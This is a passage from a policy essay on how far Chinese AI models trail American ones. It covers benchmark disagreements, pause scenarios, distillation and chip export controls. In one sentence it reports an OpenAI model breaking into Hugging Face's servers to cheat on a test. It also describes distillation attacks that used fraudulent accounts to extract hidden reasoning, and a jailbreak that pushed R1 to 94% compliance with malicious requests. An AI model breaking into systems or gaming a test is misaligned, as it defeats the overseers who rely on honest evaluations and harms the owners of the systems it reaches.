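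The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, accepted that Kimi K3's benchmark scores looked like parity with the US frontier but denied that they settled whether Chinese models had caught up. In a joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, government testers at UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cybersecurity tasks such as turning software flaws into working attacks.

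Estimates for autumn 2026 differ just as much. In October, Epoch AI put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open models took to match earlier frontier scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, about three months, and the best open American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

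### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement about the size of the lead comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On another non-public test, made up of abstract puzzles, they scored 46 and 79. DeepSeek's report, which used benchmarks the company chose, implied that V4 was only about two months behind.

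*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. One likely reason is that public questions leak into training data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics data because they overlapped with test questions, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the filter can't catch paraphrases. Developers may also tune their models for the tests that everyone reports. The private results are the better guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar work, which should matter most to a leader worried about being overtaken in AI research.

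SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same tests. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. It also found that the measured gap between the United States and China varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

Tests also stop showing a gap once both sides answer nearly everything correctly, as they now do in school-level competition mathematics, even if a large gap remains in harder work. To account for this, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, divides the years since 2022 into eras and judges each by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

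The figures also differ in which models they compare. Epoch AI's seven-month figure compares Chinese models with American ones and includes 2023, when China was much further behind. Its three- and four-month figures compare open-weight models from any country with closed ones. Because the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, people often use the open-weight lag as a stand-in for the national lead, but it leaves out any model a Chinese company keeps closed.

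The measured lead depends on the date of measurement. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every four months, and each one matches the best American model from three months earlier. The lag is three months on release day, grows to seven just before the next release, and averages five. An analyst will therefore report a narrowing lead when measuring on release day and a widening one when measuring just before the next release, even though the two countries' relative pace has not changed.

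### Narrower, wider or the same

| Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Artificial Analysis scores | 9.8 months for V3, December 2024 (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 3 months, December 2026 (Raschka) |
| Open and closed models, Epoch index | 3 months, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 4 months since January 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–10 months, most of 2025 (UK AISI) | 4–7 months, July 2026 (UK AISI) |
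| Chinese and American models | 8 months for V4 Pro, spring 2026 (CAISI) | 6 months for GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) |

The Artificial Analysis scores show the largest change, but they start from V3, a month before R1, and R1 closed much of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1 and has been larger since. This is roughly what Amodei predicted when he called the tie in reasoning models temporary. In cybersecurity, the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Together, the measurements suggest that the American lead in public models has varied between three and eight months since R1, without a clear trend. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up most of an eight-month lead and is twice as long as a three-month lead.

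A lead that stays the same in months can hide a growing difference in ability. scaling01 estimates that the length of the software tasks a model can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a leader four months ahead can do tasks twice as long, and a leader eight months ahead can do tasks four times as long.

The lag has stayed surprisingly short, given that the difference in computing power is now much larger than the one Amodei described in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget should need about 20 months to afford what the leader has just built. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was about six months behind with GLM-5.2. Budgets are a crude guide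 to the cost of any one model, but a difference this large suggests that followers get help from the leader's work, perhaps by distilling its models.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The time that matters for safety is how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level, and the two are equal only if both sides move at the same speed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) allows a rough comparison. It uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of task that a model completes half the time, and finds open models about 4.4 months behind. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those speeds, open models would need just over three months to reach the closed models' present level. A follower moving at half the leader's speed would need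 almost nine months.

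## Whether a fast follower would overtake a leader that slowed

A fast follower reaches each level of capability soon after the leader, partly by learning from the leader's work. It can stay three months behind for years without being able to reach a new level first. If the leader stops, a follower that only copies will catch up and then stall, while one with enough research of its own will overtake the leader. Measuring the lead doesn't reveal which kind a follower is, because both can trail by the same number of months while the leader keeps advancing.

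In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute to compete. It can invent better methods faster than the leader does, rebuild the leader's methods from public information, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Only invention gives it a chance of overtaking the leader, although the other two can bring it close enough to try.

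### A six-month pause

Suppose the leader pauses for six months and makes no progress, public or private. The table's units are months of the leader's usual progress. While the follower is behind, it advances at the leader's usual pace because it can copy the leader's work. Once it catches up, it advances only as fast as its own research allows.

| Follower at the start | Pace of its own research | Follower after six months |
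|---|---|---|
| 8 months behind | any | 2 months behind |
| 3 months behind | none, it only copies | level |
| 3 months behind | 30% of the leader's | 0.9 months ahead |
| 3 months behind | the same as the leader's | 3 months ahead |

A follower that starts three months behind catches up halfway through the six-month pause, so its own research matters only for the remaining three months. In general, if the pause (P months) is longer than the lead (L months), the follower finishes r × (P − L) months ahead, where r is the pace of its own research as a fraction of the leader's.

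The least certain assumption is that a follower catches up at the leader's usual pace. A follower could move faster, since it doesn't repeat the leader's failed experiments. Copying would still take time, because even a company that understood a new model on release day would have to train its own, which takes perhaps three months in Epoch AI's example.

If a leader's only rival can do nothing but copy it, the leader can pause for as long as it likes without falling behind. When it resumes, the rival will trail again by however long copying takes. Even a three-month lead would therefore be enough for safety. A government that wants a lead for power would be less satisfied, because it would have no advantage during the last three months of a six-month pause.

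### The evidence for copying

Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek's model was a distillation of GPT-4o. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, noted that OpenAI had published no evidence. They added that, if the claim was true, it was doubtful whether leading Chinese companies could build such models from scratch. But GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so its outputs could explain some of V3's general ability but not how R1 learned to work through long problems.

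Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on the open American model Olmo 3, describes a more damaging accusation in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He writes that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking OpenAI's models into revealing the step-by-step reasoning they normally hide from users. If true, this would bear directly on R1. Mahmood treated the matter as settled in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, saying DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He cited DeepSeek's own paper, but its description of using external data falls well short of admitting to such an attack.

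In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told the same committee that DeepSeek was still extracting outputs from American models, now using "new, obfuscated methods". Bloomberg News saw the memo, and the Taipei Times (2026) carried its report. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Eleven days after that memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

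In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces examples for training a reasoning model. In others, it had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is the clearest published example of a follower whose progress depends on the leader's latest release.

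Anthropic has an interest in making the practice look important, but evidence from Chinese sources also suggests that it is. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs.

It is harder to say how much this helps. Lambert thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, while the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training, but did not consider it a crucial factor. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and finding out which answers help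 is itself research.

Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, though not ten times less. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still has to make up another factor of about three. Uncounted chips and the leader's published methods could account for some of that gap, but the company's own research could still account for much of it.

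### The evidence for independent research

Parts of V3's design came from DeepSeek rather than American companies. V3 sends each token through eight small specialised parts of the network, while most comparable designs used one or two. It also uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model must keep in memory about earlier text. Epoch AI cites this technique and GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, as signs of strong research.

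These inventions mostly made known abilities cheaper. Epoch AI notes that the modern language model, the scaling laws and the reasoning model all came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute for experiments. Sceptics therefore call DeepSeek an optimiser rather than an innovator. But a company that has caught up can use a cheaper method to train a stronger model for the same money, so it doesn't need an idea as important as the reasoning model to overtake a leader that has stopped advancing.

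R1-Zero is better evidence, because DeepSeek trained it without examples of reasoning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues from this case that cutting off access to American models would not slow Chinese developers very much. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, says that developers use a stronger model's answers mainly to get training started, and that the large gains come afterwards, when the model learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are of little use at that stage, because the algorithm has to reinforce or discourage what the model being trained does. Lambert makes the same point and thinks Chinese companies are very good at this kind of training.

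DeepSeek still had two kinds of American help with R1-Zero. It started from the pretrained V3, whose data included some text from OpenAI's models, and o1 had already shown that training a model to reason was worth doing. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first, and notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A company that has to go first doesn't know which of its ideas will work. R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could train a model to reason without American examples of reasoning, but not that it would have chosen to do so without o1.

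American companies have also learned from Chinese ones. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter essay from 2026, credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques now central to the design of American models. Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in training its own model, Inkling. These cases show that some of the ideas come from companies other than the leader, but not that a Chinese company could lead the whole field.

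Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closest to taking the lead when it won Arena's front-end coding tests. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's head, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. But a model can learn a great deal from another and still beat it in one area. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to how well Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet. K3's result is good evidence against a fixed limit on what a copier can do, but because K3 is weak at cybersecurity, it is poor evidence that Moonshot could lead in the work that matters most in a takeoff.

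China has many AI researchers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers to researchers in China and reports that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. The second figure overstates the talent available to Chinese companies because, as Epoch AI notes, most of the Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

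Copying is also partly a choice. American companies pay doctors, mathematicians and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren thinks Chinese companies could hire their own experts but prefer American models' answers because they are much cheaper. If so, Chinese companies copy as much as is convenient, and would do more of their own work if they could no longer get better answers elsewhere. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent start-ups than for big technology companies such as ByteDance, which have rich data of their own.

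China therefore seems to have both followers that depend heavily on American models, such as MiniMax, and followers that depend on them much less, such as DeepSeek. A leader deciding whether to pause has to worry about the most independent follower, because one company is enough to overtake the leader. On this evidence, it is implausible that DeepSeek would make no progress with nothing to follow, but nobody has shown that it could match the leader's usual pace.

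### Whether an American slowdown would slow China

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help "pace" the industry, after an OpenAI model broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) raised the usual objection that Beijing might not join in.

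mtslive answered that China might not have to. American companies and officials often say that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. Sometimes the same people say that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. If Chinese progress is indexed to American progress, meaning that it rises only as fast as the American models it learns from, then slowing those models would slow both countries and nobody would need a treaty. The essay admits that this is speculation and asks for a measurement that nobody has made, namely how much of each new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones.

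Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe both that Chinese companies rely on capabilities taken from American models and that they could overtake a leader that paused. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on such capabilities. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The two views are compatible if Chinese companies' own research is slow but not negligible. If a follower took three months to catch up with a paused leader by copying it, then advanced at 30 per cent of the leader's earlier pace, it would be 0.9 months ahead after a six-month pause and 6.3 months ahead after a two-year pause.

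Amodei wants a slower pace, which is much safer for the leader than a pause. A follower can overtake only if its research is faster than the leader's reduced pace. If the leader worked at 50 per cent of its usual pace and the follower at 30 per cent of it, the leader would stay ahead indefinitely. If the follower instead worked at the leader's full usual pace and started three months behind, it would draw level after six months and be three months ahead after a year.

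Parrack thinks a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The Chinese company's pace would then be about 53 per cent of the American one's. If the American company paused for six months, the Chinese company would be 1.6 months ahead at the end, but it could not overtake a leader that kept working at 55 per cent of its usual speed. This estimate is based only on chips, and a difference in the quality of the researchers would change it.

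tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese models' capabilities into those that come from domestic compute, talent and data and those that derive from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, training tasks bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models as research assistants.

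A slowdown would not cut off all of these sources. Distillation stops providing anything new once the follower has absorbed the best public model, but smuggled chips keep running, and an American model that helps with research today will still help next year. So even if most of a Chinese model's ability derives from the United States, its developer might not stall when American progress does. That depends on how much each source contributes. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months depend on stopping both distillation and illicit access to chips, but doesn't separate their effects.

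Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

mtslive also suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would deprive copiers of material and preserve the American lead. But it would do little for safety, because a company that keeps improving its internal models at full speed has not given its alignment researchers any more time.

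### Stolen weights and more chips

A follower that steals the leader's model weights doesn't have to catch up. If the theft happened on the first day of the six-month pause, a follower working at 30 per cent of the leader's pace would end the pause 1.8 months ahead instead of 0.9, and one working at full pace would end it six months ahead. Theft can also give the follower models that the leader has never released, which distillation through a public service can't.

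A follower that could only copy would catch up by stealing the leader's model weights but could not overtake it, unless the stolen model could do AI research, which is the case Aschenbrenner worried about. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take it by theft or distillation, and says the leading companies are not on course to be able to keep out state attackers. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because it would give the companies time to improve their security. That works only if they improve it early, because a theft in the first month would make the next five months of security improvements much less useful.

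A pause would also give China time to acquire chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", with catching up to American chip production as the first step. A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* reports "quiet confidence" in China that national plans for chips, data centres and electricity will keep the country in the race, even if it lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines for some years.

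Six months would not much change how US and Chinese computing power compare. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent them abroad, so their supply is larger than Huawei's output. But American companies could slow their AI research without buying fewer chips. In Parrack's version, they limit the computing power they use for research and keep using AI for everything else, so both countries' stocks of chips keep growing.

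The danger from chips therefore grows with the length of the slowdown. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production made Chinese companies unlikely to narrow the capabilities gap much within two to three years, but it was much less sure about later years. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, which would extend well beyond that period and give a follower with little compute today enough time to build what it needs to take the lead.

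## The response that chip controls must restore the lead

The United States can do little about a Chinese company's talent or ideas, but it can limit how many advanced chips the company has. In late January 2025, when many people took R1 as proof that the chip controls had failed, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important. He had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier.

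### Amodei's argument in January 2025

A model's performance rises steadily with what its developer spends on training. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If a new method halves the cost, a company could get the same 40 per cent for $5 million, but Amodei says companies keep spending as much as they can afford because a more capable model is worth so much to them.

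In this example every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so a method that halves the cost adds about 6. A company that spends $10 million goes from 40 to 46 per cent, and one that spends $100 million goes from 60 to 66. The gap stays at 20 points if both can use the new method. DeepSeek had published its methods, so Amodei expected American companies to use them with much larger budgets, unless they had already found the same savings themselves.

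He thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would certainly have the chips. China couldn't make enough of its own and would have to get them from abroad, because Huawei's best chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and Huawei might not be able to make enough of them.

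Amodei did not think DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips showed that China could get millions. The chips had cost around $1 billion, and he thought a country could hide that much trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. A million chips would cost $20 billion at the same price. He therefore called well-enforced controls "the only thing" that could keep millions of chips out of China.

That leaves two possible worlds. If China gets the chips, the world is bipolar, with very powerful AI in both countries. Amodei doubted this balance would last, since China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base to support them. If China doesn't get the chips, the world is unipolar, at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies have such systems. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought a temporary lead might then become a durable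 one.

Amodei's own figures imply a smaller difference between the two worlds than he describes. If costs fall by a factor of about 4 a year, as he guessed, a system that takes 2 million chips when an American company first builds it will take 500,000 after one year and 125,000 after two. A country that can't get millions of chips would still build the system, but later. By this estimate, controls would delay China by one year if they left it with a quarter of the leader's chips, and by two years if they left it with a sixteenth. Amodei allows for this when he says it is unclear whether the unipolar world would last.

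A delay of a year or two is what people who want a lead for safety are asking for. It is much less useful to people who want power over a rival, unless the leader can use it to pull permanently ahead. Amodei's essay is about power. He writes that democracies need better models than China's "if we want to prevail", and he says in a footnote that the aim is to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance while letting everyone share in the benefits of AI. He does not suggest that the leader should use its time to slow down, test its models or work on alignment. To make its advantage last, a leader would have to do the opposite and use its best systems to develop their successors as fast as it could.

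Some readers objected to this at the time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice as one between all-powerful AI in American or Chinese hands. The description is unfriendly but close to what Amodei wrote.

### Time for safety enters the argument

Amodei gave chip controls a second purpose a year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. This is Aschenbrenner's argument with a specific policy attached. Controls also have an advantage over building faster, since they lengthen the lead by slowing the follower and do not make the most dangerous systems arrive sooner.

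Amodei thinks that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that somebody will very probably build powerful AI within those years. Controls therefore have to hold only through this "critical period". He sees no sense in selling China chips during that period, even if the sales spread American technology abroad. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

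The essay still devotes more space to power than to time. In January 2025 Amodei had discussed an American lead as if the only danger were losing it, but he had since become more worried about who would hold power in a unipolar world. His list of those who might use AI to seize or entrench power starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI. It also includes AI companies, and by implication his own. He wants firm limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda, and fears that a handful of people could end up controlling an army of drones.

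In its *2028* paper, from May 2026, Anthropic makes a different argument about safety. It says that when Chinese companies are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In this account, a longer lead would reduce that pressure, so the leader would have less reason to skimp on safety, even without giving up any months of its lead. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses a higher safety level when its advantage is larger.

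The paper also offers evidence that the follower is more careless than the leader. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that an updated version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These figures support keeping careless developers away from the frontier. They give less support to the hope that a lead alone will prevent a catastrophe, because the poorly safeguarded model exists whether it is three or eighteen months behind, and DeepSeek publishes the weights.

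Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it says would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. It does not propose delaying a model by some number of months. The idea of giving up some of the lead is in Amodei's essay.

The aim of the controls had also grown. In January 2025 Amodei wrote of "keeping democratic nations at the forefront". By May 2026 Anthropic described its objective as "creating and maintaining a lead for democracies", and estimated the existing lead at several months or more. Aiming to create a lead of one to two years implies that the existing one is too short.

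If Amodei's guess about falling costs is right, a lead of 12 to 24 months requires four to 16 times the follower's compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which would mean a lead of 21 months. Parrack's estimate of the present ratio, about nine to one, already implies a lead of 19 months, yet the measured lead has been three to eight months. Anthropic says Chinese companies make up the difference by evading the chip controls and distilling American models. If so, stricter chip controls would not be enough to produce the lead Anthropic wants, and it therefore asks for action against both evasion and distillation.

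Controls might also make a race more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a policy that doubled both the lead and enmity would leave safety unchanged. Anthropic doesn't consider this risk, and Amodei's hope that the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead" is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

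### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, made the opposite case within days of R1's release. Its central claim is that scarcity had made Chinese engineers better. They could not simply add more of the best chips, so they had to use the chips they had more efficiently. American engineers, with almost unlimited computing power, felt less pressure to do the same. Brookings thinks China will inevitably make leading chips of its own, and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods. On this view, the controls may have been speeding up China's progress.

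A week later *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, answered the claim that the controls had backfired. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, who study computing power at RAND, pointed out that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months for twelve years. Most of this progress came before the controls existed, and American companies with plenty of chips made much of it. They also argued that scarcity limits the number of experiments a company can run, and so the number of good ideas it can find. If scarcity made developers more inventive, start-ups with very few chips would be leading the field.

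That last argument goes a little too far. A start-up with twenty chips can't train a large model, so its failure is no evidence about a company with tens of thousands. A shortage could well help a company with as many chips as DeepSeek and still cripple one with far fewer. The Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank that supports the controls, deals with the point better in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). It accepts that the controls forced DeepSeek's engineers to look for tricks, but adds that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90 per cent of their computing power to become more creative.

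The best evidence for defenders of the controls comes from DeepSeek's own chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had little reason to invent this, because Chinese officials and state media usually describe the controls as futile, and telling Washington that they work does not help a Chinese executive who wants them lifted. Anthropic reports similar complaints from other Chinese companies, including one from an executive at a large cloud provider, who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge".

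Amodei's defence is in tension with Liang's complaint. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's inventiveness. He said the company had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the large American developers and was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than them. If he is right, DeepSeek is a poor example both of scarcity producing efficiency and of controls holding a Chinese company back. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if Liang was thinking about the models he wanted to train next and Amodei about the ones DeepSeek had already trained.

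The defenders agreed that the controls had not yet had time to work. The foundation counts the controls as fully in force from October 2023, when Washington banned the H800. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver, so American companies were only starting to receive Nvidia's Blackwell chips in January 2025. Blackwell was the first Nvidia generation that China had never been able to buy legally. The foundation expected the American advantage to become clear as Chinese companies' stockpiled chips aged and American companies replaced theirs with better ones. By that timetable, the effect should have been visible between late 2025 and late 2026.

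V3 is weak evidence against the controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had been allowed to sell. It is stronger evidence that Washington writes the rules too slowly. According to RAND, the Commerce Department realised within a month of introducing the controls in October 2022 that the H800 defeated their purpose, but did not ban it until October 2023. With a faster ban, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market that computes 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. Defenders of the controls therefore call for smarter ones. But a safety margin produced by controls would still depend on the same government, which took eleven months to act on a mistake it had already noticed.

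### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Some of the chips, including High-Flyer's A100s, reached China before a ban began. Chinese companies also bought high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, before the US banned its sale to China. Reports of that ban came out in July 2024, but it took effect only in December. Lin and Heim think Chinese buyers probably used those five months to stockpile enough memory to keep Chinese chip production going for a while.

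Other chips got through because the 2022 controls restricted chips by the wrong measure. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* found that officials underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips, and relied too much on limiting the speed of connections between chips, which a manufacturer could understate or let customers change after the sale. Chinese manufacturing surprised them too. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor made by the Chinese company SMIC at 7 nanometres, much finer than the 14 to 16 nanometres the controls were meant to hold China to. According to RAND, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made at least several hundred thousand controlled processor dies for Huawei before a rule in January 2025 addressed the problem.

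Chip smuggling has been larger than Amodei's argument suggested. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced American chips to China. That is two and a half times what Amodei thought a country could hide, although prosecutors did detect it. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips the United States had banned from sale to China.

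Renting computing power abroad raises a different difficulty for chip controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys advanced chips and rents out their computing power, including to Chinese firms. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. American officials are investigating. Megaspeed could buy chips openly in Singapore and Chinese customers could use them remotely, even if Amodei is right that nobody can secretly ship $10 billion worth of chips across a border.

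Renting chips had been a known weakness in the controls for years. American export law covers the sale of a chip but did not clearly cover a Chinese company using that chip over the internet. Brookings mentioned the gap in January 2025, and the Foundation for American Innovation wanted Congress to close it. A bill to do so, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed it again on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

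These loopholes make the debate hard to settle. Defenders of the controls can attribute every good Chinese model to a gap Washington has yet to close, and critics to the ingenuity of engineers working with scarce chips. A fair test would need a few years of controls without large gaps, but the controls have had large gaps every year so far.

### What happened to the controls

In early 2025, Amodei, Lin and Heim, and the Foundation for American Innovation all wanted a ban on the H20 as the next step. The H20 is slow at calculation, but its fast memory suits it to running a finished model. Reasoning models made fast memory more valuable because they produce long answers, and training them by R1's method requires generating many attempts at each problem. A chip that is good at producing text is therefore also useful for training a reasoning model.

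The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025, but three months later it reversed the decision and assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In May it had also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a much wider scheme that the Biden administration had issued in its last days and that would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world.

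In December 2025 the administration went further and began to approve sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review licence applications for such sales case by case instead of starting from the usual presumption of refusal. The Commerce Department says the rule added strict national-security conditions. But people inside the department told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

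The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

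Few of these chips reached China. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). One reason was that Beijing required its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the chips each company had American permission to buy had to stay outside the mainland. By then Chinese chips had taken much of the domestic market. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite the approvals.

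The Chinese government's reluctance gives some support to critics who think controls push China to develop its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big subsidy programmes began years before the controls and have not made China competitive. Both can be true, because China already wanted independence before the controls, but the US gave Chinese buyers a good reason to look for other suppliers when it banned a chip in April and allowed its sale again in July.

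While allowing these sales, Washington tried to close gaps in its controls abroad. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever that firm is. Officials then disagreed about whether the earlier rules had allowed such sales without a licence. If they had, Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips this way for 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

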